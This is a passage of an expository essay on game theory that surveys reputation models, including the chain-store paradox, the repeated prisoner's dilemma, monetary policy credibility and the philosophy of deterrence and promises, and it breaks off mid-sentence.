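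Kreps and Wilson also find a rather perverse equilibrium. It can arise when there are two towns, *b* is 0.5 and entrants think the store is tough with probability 2/3. The first entrant comes in, and both types of store accommodate her. Even a tough store avoids a fight, because the last entrant would take it as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude this equilibrium by requiring that fighting more often never make a store seem less tough. Equilibrium play is then unique, except when the initial belief is exactly a power of *b*. Their model therefore still relies on a judgement about how to interpret unexpected moves, but a much milder one than forward induction does.

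If the same entrant returns in every town, the store may also be unsure whether she gains by entering even when she has to fight. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and each tries to outlast the other. In a continuous-time version, fighting costs the store 1 per unit of time, and the store gains *at* if the entrant gives up with time *t* remaining. The store is willing to go on only if she gives up at a rate of 1/(*at*), which is low when much of the game is left. So two ordinary players can fight a long and costly price war, each pretending to be tougher than it is.

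### A limit on the number of price wars

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) let entrants suspect that the store simply follows a rule of always fighting. Entrants also differ in how attractive their alternatives are, so some may enter despite the risk.

A counting argument shows how far the suspicion can protect the store. Suppose an entrant would get 1 by sharing the market, 0 in a price war, and at least 0.75 by staying out. She comes in only if she thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/4. If the store then fights, her successors' belief in the rule grows more than fourfold, by Bayes' theorem. Since that belief can't exceed 1, a store that always fights will face at most four entrants if the belief starts at one in a thousand, however many towns there are. The limit is nine if it starts at one in a million, and fourteen if it starts at one in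 a billion.

When there are two towns and the doubt shrinks towards zero, an ordinary store almost never fights in the first. But if it did fight, the chance that the last entrant would stay out would not shrink to zero. The same happened in the three-move game, where player 2 would continue one time in three however rare givers were. As the doubt vanishes, agents come to act as backward induction predicts, but what others expect of them would still depend on what they did.

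The entrants don't have to be unsure about the store themselves. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants and three equally likely situations. The store always fights in one situation and is harmless in the other two. Fighting costs a harmless store 0.2, and it gains 1 by having a town to itself. The entrant who chooses first always knows which situation she is in. The later entrant recognises one of the harmless situations but can't tell the other from the one where the store always fights. A harmless store doesn't know which of the two harmless situations it is in.

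If a harmless store accommodates the first entrant, the later entrant learns that it is harmless and enters. If it fights, there is an even chance that the later entrant remains unsure and stays out, so fighting is worth −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The store would therefore fight, and the first entrant stays out. This happens even when everyone knows that the store is harmless, because the store doesn't know that the later entrant knows. The backward induction in Selten's game requires the store's preferences to be common knowledge, and it can fail when everyone merely knows them.

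### Imitating tit-for-tat

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) then applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They suppose that one player, Column, believes there is a small probability *q* that the other, Row, plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

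Scale the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is now negative. The argument goes as follows:

1. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that he is ordinary. Backward induction then applies, and they defect from there to the end for a payoff of 0.
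2. With *n* rounds left, Column can cooperate until Row defects. If he plays tit-for-tat, she gets *n*. If he doesn't, he can exploit her once. So after a round in which she cooperated, she can expect at least *qn* + *b*.
3. Row can copy tit-for-tat. Because he repays each defection in the next round, his total can't fall short of hers by more than *a* − *b*.
4. By defecting now, Row gains at most *a* and gives up all of this. While enough rounds remain, he does better to keep copying tit-for-tat.

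Kreps and colleagues show that Row behaves like a tit-for-tat player while more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q* rounds remain, where *q* is the chance Column gives to Row playing tit-for-tat. On Luce and Raiffa's payoffs, *a* is 1.125 and *b* is −0.125, so if *q* is one in ten, the threshold is 29.5 rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, Row then behaves like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 71. There may be equilibria in which Column defects early, but in any equilibrium that the players couldn't both improve on, neither defects in the first 70.

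This limit doesn't depend on the length of the game, so the players cooperate in nearly every round of a very long one. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose. With a doubt of one in a hundred, it rises to 277 rounds, so it doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game of 100 rounds.

### What a patient player can secure

All these results concern particular games and equilibria. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about one long-lived player who meets a succession of short-lived ones. Her Stackelberg strategy is the fixed course of action she would most like to commit to. If the short-lived players give any positive probability to her always following it, then she gets at least a certain payoff in every Nash equilibrium. As she becomes more patient, this minimum approaches what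 she would get if she could commit.

The reason is the same kind of counting that limits the number of price wars. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) contains a game that can serve as an example. We can interpret its players as the firm with the customised product and its customers, who can now buy a standard product instead. The firm's payoff is listed first.

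| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single period, the only equilibrium is for the firm to exert low effort and customers to choose the standard product, which gives each a payoff of 1. The firm would like to commit to high effort, because customers would then choose the customised product and the firm's payoff would rise to 2.

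Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm always makes a high effort, and that everyone can see its effort afterwards. An ordinary firm can copy this behaviour. A customer chooses the standard product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most 1/2. When she turns out to be wrong, the belief that the firm always makes a high effort at least doubles. After six such customers it is at least 0.64, and no later customer can think high effort less likely than that. In general, if the initial belief is *μ* and customers hold back only when they put the chance of high effort at *π* or less, the number *k* who hold back must satisfy

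$$\frac{\mu}{\pi^{k}} \le 1.$$

So the firm loses at most six periods. Suppose these come first, the firm gets nothing in them, and it values each period at 99% of the one before. Its average payoff is still 2 × 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.88. The firm may have a better strategy, but no equilibrium can give it less than this, because it could always switch to copying.

The argument works only if customers can see what the firm would have done. Levine and Fudenberg point out that the bound has to change in games where players take turns, because different strategies may then look the same. If customers could see the firm's effort only after buying the customised product, the seventh customer would learn nothing from six who had declined it.

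### Reputations that fade

Observers often see only an imperfect sign of what an agent did. Cripps and colleagues show that, in such cases, the agent can't permanently maintain a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium of the single-period game.

Suppose customers see whether the product turned out well, which happens with probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.2 after low effort. If they were sure that even an ordinary firm would exert high effort, the result wouldn't change their belief about the firm's type. But then an ordinary firm could exert low effort without hurting its reputation. So, at least where customers' decisions depend only on their current belief, an ordinary firm must exert low effort some of the time. The results are then informative in every period, and customers almost surely learn the firm's type eventually. Cripps and colleagues prove that this conclusion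 holds in every Nash equilibrium.

One lapse does little harm to a firm with a good reputation. Say customers are 99% sure that the firm always tries hard, and would expect an ordinary firm not to try hard. A bad result lowers the odds from 99:1 to about 12:1, so customers are still more than 92% sure and keep buying. But the evidence from many such lapses adds up.

This is consistent with the lower bound, which Fudenberg and Levine extended to imperfect observation in 1992. The bound applies to the firm's average payoff over its whole life, seen from the beginning, and a fairly patient firm can earn most of that before its customers learn its type. With these probabilities, a patient firm can average close to 2 if customers have some doubt about its type, but at most about 1.86 if they have none.

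Reputation can last longer if the agent's type may change. When a firm might get new managers at any time, customers never finish learning about it, so its present effort continues to affect what they expect. Cripps and colleagues think that models of long-run reputation should include some possibility of this kind of change.

Missing records can cause similar problems. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) models two ways in which information about people who help one another can go missing. If nobody sees an act, the person's old reputation may stay in place, so a hidden misdeed doesn't damage it. Or the reputation may be unavailable for a time, and others treat the person as unknown, whether their record was good or bad.

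Forgetting is sometimes an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a rug. The seller asks $10,000, but the buyer is convinced that the rug is worth only $2,000 to the seller. Ordinarily, each may waste time holding out to seem stubborn. If the buyer can make himself keep forgetting what has happened, he can offer $4,000 every time, and the seller gains nothing by holding out because the buyer won't remember it.

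However, a very short record can be enough. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), people meet one partner when young and another when old, and the only link between the meetings is a single mark against those who behaved badly. Young people who would otherwise exploit their partners may hold back to keep a clear record. How well this works depends on what the next partner can infer from a clear record, so a system that erases marks to be forgiving can remove the incentive to avoid them.

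Long individual records eventually show which people are only pretending, so people in the model in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) meet anonymously and have only limited memory of one another.

### Reputations that do harm

In the cases so far, the agent has gained by acting like the type that others think it might be. *Bad Reputation* (2003), by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, describes a case in which concern for reputation ruins an honest mechanic's business. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to make the right repair, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Motorists know which repairs earlier customers received but not whether they needed them, and would rather stay away than hire a mechanic who makes the same repair whatever the fault.

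Every new engine makes the mechanic look more dishonest, even if the car needed it. At some level of suspicion, motorists stop coming. Just below that level, an honest mechanic who replaces an engine loses all his later customers, so if he is patient he does a tune-up instead. Motorists can foresee this, so they expect a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a dishonest one, whatever is wrong with the car, and they stay away at this lower level too. The same reasoning applies just below the new level, and so on down to the motorists' initial suspicion. As the mechanic becomes more patient, the most he can earn in any equilibrium falls towards zero.

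Levine and Fudenberg's bound doesn't help the honest mechanic, because motorists who stay away see no repairs that could show them he is honest. A single tune-up would prove it, since a dishonest mechanic never does one. But motorists know that he would now do a tune-up even on a car that needed a new engine, in order to prove his honesty, so none of them wants to hire him.

The chain store and the mechanic differ in which odd type people suspect they might be. An ordinary store benefits from looking like a fighter, while an honest mechanic has to try not to look like a cheat.

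### Which odd types?

Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from a long game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one" make that choice. Their suspicion was well founded. Cripps and colleagues cite a 1986 proof of what they call a reputation folk theorem for finitely repeated games, under which suitable doubts can support a very wide range of outcomes.

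In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the effect of a small doubt about a player depends on what the doubt is about. Instead of a tit-for-tat player, Kreps and colleagues consider one who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, there is no cooperation. The other player is sure to defect in the last round, so someone who likes cooperation only when it is mutual will defect then too, and the usual backward induction rules out cooperation in every earlier round. If both players' preferences are in doubt, they may cooperate until near the end, but there are also equilibria in which they don't. The doubt therefore has to be about whether a player will respond to what the other does, since a doubt about whether he is nice is not enough.

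The bound answers much of this objection when one patient player faces a series of short-lived ones, because it requires only that the Stackelberg type have some positive probability, whatever other types people consider. Milgrom and Roberts make a similar point about their own model. Entrants could also suspect that the store never fights, or that it fights until a certain number of towns remain and then stops. The equilibrium keeps the same general character as long as entrants give some probability to the store always fighting. But there is no such assurance when both players are long-lived, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

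Milgrom and Roberts also suggest choosing among odd types by favouring those whose presence leads to behaviour consistent with them. A store that always fights meets this test, because ordinary stores will act the same way for most of the game. Milgrom and Roberts don't develop the idea, and it seems unlikely to narrow the choice much.

A small doubt can matter even when no one suspects that the agent is an unusual type. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation. This makes the backward-induction result look fragile, but it doesn't let us predict what will happen instead, since the same departure also allows many other outcomes.

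Trockel accepts that anyone who models real markets should allow for such doubts and need not worry about the chain-store paradox. He objects that Selten asked about players who have no doubts, so the 1982 models change the game instead of answering him. This seems right. The models show that a player's expectations are independent of history only if she is completely certain about the other player, which people rarely are. They don't establish what a rational entrant should think if she did have that certainty.

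In practice, an entrant may have good evidence about which types of firm exist. Milgrom and Roberts mention ocean shipping, where government studies early in the twentieth century found that established lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. A company considering that trade could look at how earlier newcomers had fared and estimate what share of firms always fight.

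## Can expectations depend on conduct when no one doubts what the agent is like?

In the 1982 models, an agent's conduct changes expectations because observers have some doubt about its type. But two players who fully know each other's preferences can also base their expectations on conduct if they keep meeting and no round is certain to be the last.

### How patient the players must be

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 5 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets −5. Each player values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now, where the discount factor *δ* is between 0 and 1. Both follow what Rasmusen calls the Grim Strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

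A player who keeps cooperating can expect

$$5 + 5\delta + 5\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-\delta}.$$

If he defects, he gets 10 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when 5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 10, so *δ* must be at least 1/2. Rasmusen gets the same answer and expresses it as an interest rate of 100% per round, which only extremely impatient players would exceed. In general, if mutual cooperation pays *R*, mutual defection pays *P* and exploiting a cooperator pays *T*, the condition is

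$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With Luce and Raiffa's payoffs of 0.9, 0.1 and 1, a discount factor of 1/9 is enough.

The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Under the Grim Strategy they are, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. Tit-for-tat usually doesn't meet this condition. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round, so a patient victim would rather overlook the defection and return to 5.

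The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues. Two players who don't mind waiting, but who know that each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, have a *δ* of 0.6. They can therefore cooperate in a game that lasts two and a half rounds on average, although they couldn't if they knew it would last exactly 100. Rasmusen stresses that the game must not be certain to end by some fixed date. If the players know it will be over by round 100, that round is a possible last round, and the usual backward induction can start there.

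An endless game isn't always enough to sustain cooperation. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) gives an example in which the players start out very patient, but their discount factor gradually falls towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If exploiting a cooperator gives 4, the players can cooperate, because they need a discount factor of at least 1/2 and always have it. If it gives 5, they need at least 0.6. Their discount factor eventually falls below that, and from then on they will certainly defect. By backward induction from that point, they also defect in every earlier round, even though the game never ends.

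### What a defection changes

Under the Grim Strategy, a defection changes what both players expect next even when it reveals nothing about either of them. Suppose one player presses the wrong button, and both can see that it was an accident. An observer trying to learn his type would have no reason to think worse of him. But both players, including the one who made the mistake, defect from then on because each correctly expects the other to.

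If both players defect in every round whatever has happened, they are also in equilibrium, and their expectations don't depend on history at all.

### A known end with two possible last rounds

The players can follow such a rule even when they know which round is the last, if the single-round game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose each player may also quit for a round. A quitter gets 0, and anyone who stays in while the other quits loses 1. The row player's payoff comes first.

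| | Cooperate | Defect | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 7 | −1, 0 |
| Defect | 7, 0 | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Quit | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, both players defecting is an equilibrium, and so is both quitting. Both cooperating is not, since either player could get 7 instead of 5 by switching.

If the game is played exactly twice, the players can plan to cooperate in the first round, then defect in the second if both cooperated and quit otherwise. A player who keeps to the plan gets 5 + 3 = 8, while one who defects in the first round gets 7 + 0 = 7, so the plan is an equilibrium. It remains one in the second round, whatever happened in the first, because neither player gains by departing alone from mutual defection or mutual quitting. In a game of 100 rounds, they could cooperate in the first 99. If their choices did not depend on earlier rounds, they could get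 at most 3 per round.

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna 1985) proved a general result of this kind. Under weak conditions, a long enough game has equilibria with average payoffs close to those of any possible single-round outcome that gives each player at least what the others can't prevent him from getting. The main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single round, as both players do here (3 and 0). *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith 1995) found a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It can be enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at first, if the threat of the lower one can make him act in ways that give a second player something to lose, and so on through the group.

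Benoît and Krishna (1996) treat every repeated game as a stretch of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game". The players can sustain almost any conduct in the ordinary rounds if the end-game has several equilibria and each player has enough to lose from a switch between them. Benoît and Krishna suggest that other explanations of cooperation in finite games, including those that rely on a small doubt about a player's type, work by creating such a threat at the end.

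The obvious difficulty with the threat is that after a defection in the first round of the two-round game, the players are supposed to quit and get nothing, when they could both defect and get 3. If they can talk before the second round, they may agree to forget what happened. But if they expect to agree on this, a first-round defection will go unpunished and neither will cooperate. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, accept that equilibria like this one may be vulnerable to renegotiation, and study which payoffs remain possible when players can renegotiate.

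Backward induction therefore guarantees history-independent expectations only if every subgame has a single solution. The chain-store game meets this condition, because the store has one best response in town 20, and working backward from there determines play in every earlier town. In the game with quitting, someone who works back from the end finds two solutions at the first step. He could assume that the players will choose the same one after every history, as Harsanyi and Selten's principle of subgame consistency requires, but backward induction gives him no reason to. An endless game has no last round from which backward induction could start.

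### Markov perfect equilibrium

Many economists do make this further assumption. A player's strategy is Markov if it depends on the past only through things that affect present or future payoffs. If two countries fish the same waters, for example, each can base its catch on how many fish are left, but not on which country caught the rest. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives a general definition, which requires players to treat two histories alike if both histories leave everyone with the same options and the same preferences over what happens next. A Markov perfect equilibrium consists of Markov strategies that are best replies to one another after every history.

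In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, past moves don't affect later payoffs, so the only Markov perfect equilibrium is constant defection. Cooperation in the first round of the two-round game above is also impossible in a Markov perfect equilibrium.

Maskin and Tirole give practical and philosophical reasons for the restriction. It usually leaves far fewer equilibria, so a model's predictions are sharper, and it makes models easier to estimate and simulate. Markov strategies are also the simplest that are consistent with rationality. They exclude what Maskin and Tirole call "bootstrapping", where each player responds to some past event only because the others do, as in the Grim Strategy. They also express the ideas that bygones are bygones and that minor causes should have minor effects.

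The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein objected to the claim of simplicity. Suppose a bargainer's strategy is always to demand half of the surplus, but he has demanded 60% in each of the first seventeen periods. If the other side still expects him to demand half next time, it has not learned from experience, and models of repeated dealings are supposed to capture such learning. Maskin and Tirole sympathise, but reply that Rubinstein is describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences. In a model with that uncertainty, players can learn about each other's types under the Markov restriction. This answers Rubinstein if the bargainer's type explains his seventeen demands. It doesn't explain why players without such doubts should ignore a rule that would benefit them both.

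Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, acknowledge that there are few principled reasons for restricting attention to Markov equilibria, and try to supply one. They consider a chain store that faces an endless series of entrants, each of whom sees only what happened in the previous town. In one unusual equilibrium, entry can be rare. The store fights any entry with probability one half, whatever happened before, so on Selten's payoffs an entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. She can therefore stay out after a fight or a quiet town, but enter more often after an accommodation. If the store values each town at 80% of the one before, it is willing to randomise when an accommodation raises the chance of the next entry by exactly 50 percentage points. The store's conduct then changes what it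 expects the next entrant to do, even though it doesn't change what entrants expect of the store.

Small private variations in payoffs destroy this equilibrium. If one entrant has slightly higher costs than another, each strictly prefers either entering or staying out. An entrant then has no reason to respond to a past event unless it changes what she expects the store to do. Later entrants soon can't see the event, so they can't respond to it, and the store then has no reason to respond to it either. So everyone ignores the event, the store accommodates and each entrant comes in. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that only Markov equilibria survive such variations when players move one at a time and all but one can see only a limited part of the past. Their argument doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who move simultaneously can each respond to the past because the other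 does.

### Governments that take expectations as given

Economic policy depends heavily on what people expect governments to do. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why an obvious objection to binding a government by rules fails. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the case for rules had until then been open to the objection that a government with discretion could simply adopt whatever policy was desirable.

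In their terms, a policy is consistent if the government's choice in each period is the best one given what has already happened and that it will choose in the same way later. They illustrate the problem with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best for the government to build dams to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. If people had been certain that the government wouldn't build dams, they would have lived elsewhere. By the time the government decides about the dams, people have already chosen where to live, so it ignores how their forecast of its decision affected that choice.

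Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected this, they would have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously recommend this policy, and argue that economists were recommending its equivalent for inflation.

In their model, the government considers the whole future effect of each decision, but nothing makes future policymakers take account of how people's forecasts of future policy affect decisions today. They don't blame the problem on stupidity, bad intentions or short-sightedness. It doesn't come from conflicts of interest among the public either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it more surprising than ordinary complaints about bad government because it arises even when all households are identical.

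Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that adjusts a tax credit for investment. It calculates the best policy on the assumption that firms' investment behaviour will stay the same. Firms adapt to the policy, economists estimate their behaviour again, and the government calculates a new policy. In one example, performance improved for the first two rounds and then deteriorated, and the process settled on a policy decidedly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the economy's fluctuations grew with every round. These results are for particular numbers. The process settled down in most of their examples, but always on a policy that they could improve on with a simple rule.

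In this argument, the public forecasts policy from the government's aims and situation and doesn't need to watch what it has done, so a new administration with different aims can change expectations immediately. A binding rule also works without a track record, because it removes some of the government's later options. Kydland and Prescott suggest, for instance, that new laws on monetary and fiscal policy should take effect only after two years.

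### Inflation and lost trust

A government that nobody can bind may still keep inflation down if people respond to what it does. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, suppose that its cost in each period is

$$z = \frac{a}{2}\pi^2 - b(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Here *π* is inflation, *π<sup>e</sup>* is the inflation people expected, and *a* and *b* are positive. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows at an increasing rate. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which may raise employment or reduce the real value of government debt. US public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

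Under discretion, the government takes *π<sup>e</sup>* as given. An extra unit of inflation adds *aπ* to the first term and brings a benefit of *b*, so it chooses

$$\pi = \frac{b}{a}.$$

People can work this out, so they expect inflation of *b*/*a*. Because nobody is surprised, the government gets no benefit from the inflation and bears a loss of *b*²/2*a*. A binding rule of zero inflation would reduce the loss to 0. But if people expected zero inflation, the government would do best to choose *b*/*a* anyway, for a loss of −*b*²/2*a*.

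Barro and Gordon then let people respond to the previous period. The government announces an inflation rate *π*\*. If last period's inflation was what people expected, they expect *π*\* now. If it wasn't, they expect *b*/*a* for one period, and trust returns once the government has delivered that rate. By cheating, the government gains

$$\frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{b}{a} - \pi^*\right)^2.$$

In the next period it has the cost of discretion instead of the cost of the rule. If it values next period's costs at *q* times the present ones, the loss is worth

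$$q\,\frac{a}{2}\left[\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^2 - \pi^{*2}\right].$$

The government keeps its word if the loss is at least as large as the gain. For any *π*\* below *b*/*a*, both sides can be divided by (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − *π*\*), which leaves

$$\frac{b}{a} - \pi^* \le q\left(\frac{b}{a} + \pi^*\right).$$

The lowest rate that satisfies this is

$$\pi^* = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

Barro and Gordon use the same two formulas, except that they let *b* and *q* vary at random and take their averages. In the following example, *a* is 1, *b* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and inflation is in per cent.

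| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a rule of zero | 0 | 10 | −50 |
| Binding rule of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate that trust can sustain | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Discretion | 10 | 10 | 50 |

If *q* were 0.9, the best sustainable rate would be about 0.5%. The rate can't be zero for any *q* below 1, because cheating on a rule of zero brings a gain of *b*²/2*a* now and an equal loss a period later. Barro and Gordon expect *q* to be low during a war, which would help explain why inflation is high then.

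They call this mechanism reputation, although the public already knows the government's preferences and so learns nothing about them. The public stops trusting the government after a surprise because a government that people don't trust will choose *b*/*a*. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the mechanism fails if everyone knows which period is last. Benoit and Krishna's way around a known end doesn't work here either, because the one-period game has only one equilibrium.

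Trust can also survive some surprises. Suppose people form their expectations before the government learns how valuable surprise inflation is that period. With *q* still at 0.5, let *b* be 16 in an emergency and 4 in a calm period, each half of the time. The best sustainable rule is then inflation of about 9.3% in an emergency and −2.7% in a calm period. The average is still 3.3%, which is what people expect. In calm periods the government accepts painful deflation so that people will keep expecting low inflation and a surprise will help when it matters most. This works only if people can tell afterwards whether the emergency was real.

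### Too many equilibria

The same model has many other equilibria. If people withdraw their trust for one period and *q* is 0.5, the government would keep to any announced inflation rate from 3.3% to 10%. The length of the punishment is also arbitrary. If *q* is 0.9 and people withdraw their trust for two periods, the loss from breaking a zero-inflation rule is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times the gain, so the government would keep even that rule. Rasmusen considers it meaningless to claim that particular conduct arises in a perfect equilibrium of an endless game, since almost any conduct does.

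Each person's forecast is right only if other people respond to a broken promise as he assumes. Millions of people who never discuss the matter would have to settle on the same standard of good conduct and the same period of distrust, which is a serious problem for a theory of expectations.

Barro and Gordon suggest that the government could choose for them. It announces a rate at the start, and people judge its performance against that rate, so it announces the best one it can sustain. An announcement gives people something to coordinate on, especially if the rule is simple. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules for the related reason that everyone can see when a policymaker has broken one. But Barro and Gordon assume that people will follow the announcement, and ignoring it would be just as consistent with rational expectations.

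The length of the punishment is harder to settle. In the basic model the government never cheats, so punishment never happens and making it last forever does no harm. If events outside the government's control affect inflation, people will sometimes punish the government for bad luck, and a limited period of distrust is probably best. Barro and Gordon admit this doesn't show that people would choose the best length.

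The Markov restriction would remove the problem, because past inflation has no effect on later payoffs in this model. But it would leave only the discretionary outcome, with inflation of *b*/*a* in every period, and so rule out the response to conduct that the model was meant to explain.

Barro and Gordon also consider models in which the public is unsure of the government's preferences, which sometimes leaves a single equilibrium. They didn't pursue this approach in 1983 because they had nothing interesting to say about why policymakers' tastes should differ. They thought it might become worthwhile if policymakers represented different interest groups, some of which gain more from inflation than others.

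## Is it rational to keep a promise or carry out a threat when no later dealings depend on it?

Barro and Gordon's government keeps its word because people will form new expectations next period, and a chain store fights in its first town because nineteen more entrants are watching. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from Hume so that no later dealings follow. Two farmers would each do better harvesting together than alone. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. After the harvest, the first farmer will sell up and retire to Florida, where he will meet nobody from the district, and he doesn't care how his neighbour fares. Once the neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so they harvest alone.

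These are the last two moves of the three-move game, and reputation can't change them. The neighbour may still be able to tell what the first farmer intends, though. Gauthier assumes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor deceiver, so a sincere intention to return the help would get the farmer his harvest. But by the time he has to act on that intention, he already has the help he wanted.

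### Three cases

The best-known example is in Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at night in a desert. The only other driver stops, and he offers her a reward for taking him home, though he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what will be worse for himself. Suppose getting home is worth $10,000 to him, he offers $1,000, and the trip costs her $100. Once home, he would save $1,000 by breaking his promise. She can tell that he would break it, so she drives on.

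In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a rich man who studies human choice will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at detecting intentions, but he doesn't care whether you actually drink. Nobody loses anything if you don't, whereas breaking the promise in the desert case costs the driver money.

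Nuclear retaliation is the third case. Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, sets out the preferences that cause the trouble. A nation would most like not to suffer an attack. If an attack comes anyway, it would rather not retaliate, because retaliation only adds to the devastation. Let these outcomes be worth 0 and −50, and an attack followed by retaliation −100. Suppose the enemy attacks with probability 0.8 if it expects no retaliation and 0.1 if it expects retaliation. A nation that sincerely intends to retaliate can then expect 0.1 × −100 = −10, and one that doesn't can expect 0.8 × −50 = −40. (Real states usually have later dealings to think about, which this example leaves out.)

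| Case | When the other party forms its expectation | If it expects the act | If it doesn't | Cost of the act when the time comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | At the roadside | Home, with $1,000 to pay | Stranded | $1,000 |
| Toxin | Midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | Nothing | A day's illness |
| Retaliation | Before any attack | 1 chance in 10 of an attack | 8 chances in 10 | 50 more units of harm |

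The hitchhiker and the toxin drinker have to act only if they have got what they wanted, while the retaliator has to carry out her threat only if it has failed.

Any of these agents would gladly bind themselves in advance. Gauthier imagines spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth at eight. If that convinced the donor, a million dollars would be worth the discomfort. Kavka suggested that a nation could similarly delegate the decision to retaliate. These are commitments in the ordinary sense, and they change the options the agent has later. Gauthier argues that if the couch is worthwhile, deciding to drink must be better, since it brings the same million without the bad night. But a decision, unlike the straps, still leaves you able to refuse the toxin in the morning.

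### Intending what you will have no reason to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, started the modern debate about such intentions. It turns on three claims that can't all be true:

- A rational agent can intend to retaliate.
- It would be irrational for her to retaliate.
- A rational agent can't intend to do what she knows it would be irrational for her to do.

Kavka denies that a rational agent can have the intention. He thinks it would be right to form it and that some people could, but that rational and morally good people could not unless they first corrupted themselves in some way. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he writes that such "evil" intentions "may pave the road to heaven", since they can prevent a serious offence without harming anyone.

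Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues instead that a fully rational agent can form the intention to retaliate while knowing that carrying it out would be irrational. His example assumes that a sincere threat of massive retaliation is by far the best protection, with only a minimal risk of having to carry it out. He calls this a "huge and controversial assumption" about the real world.

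In 1984 Gauthier took the remaining way out and denied that retaliating would be irrational.

### Cooperating with cooperators

In his account of promises in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares ways of choosing rather than single acts. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those he expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

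Suppose people meet once, in pairs, to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each first tries to judge whether the other is disposed to cooperate. Each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator, while the straightforward maximiser judges him correctly and exploits him. In all other meetings both defect.

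A constrained maximiser can then expect

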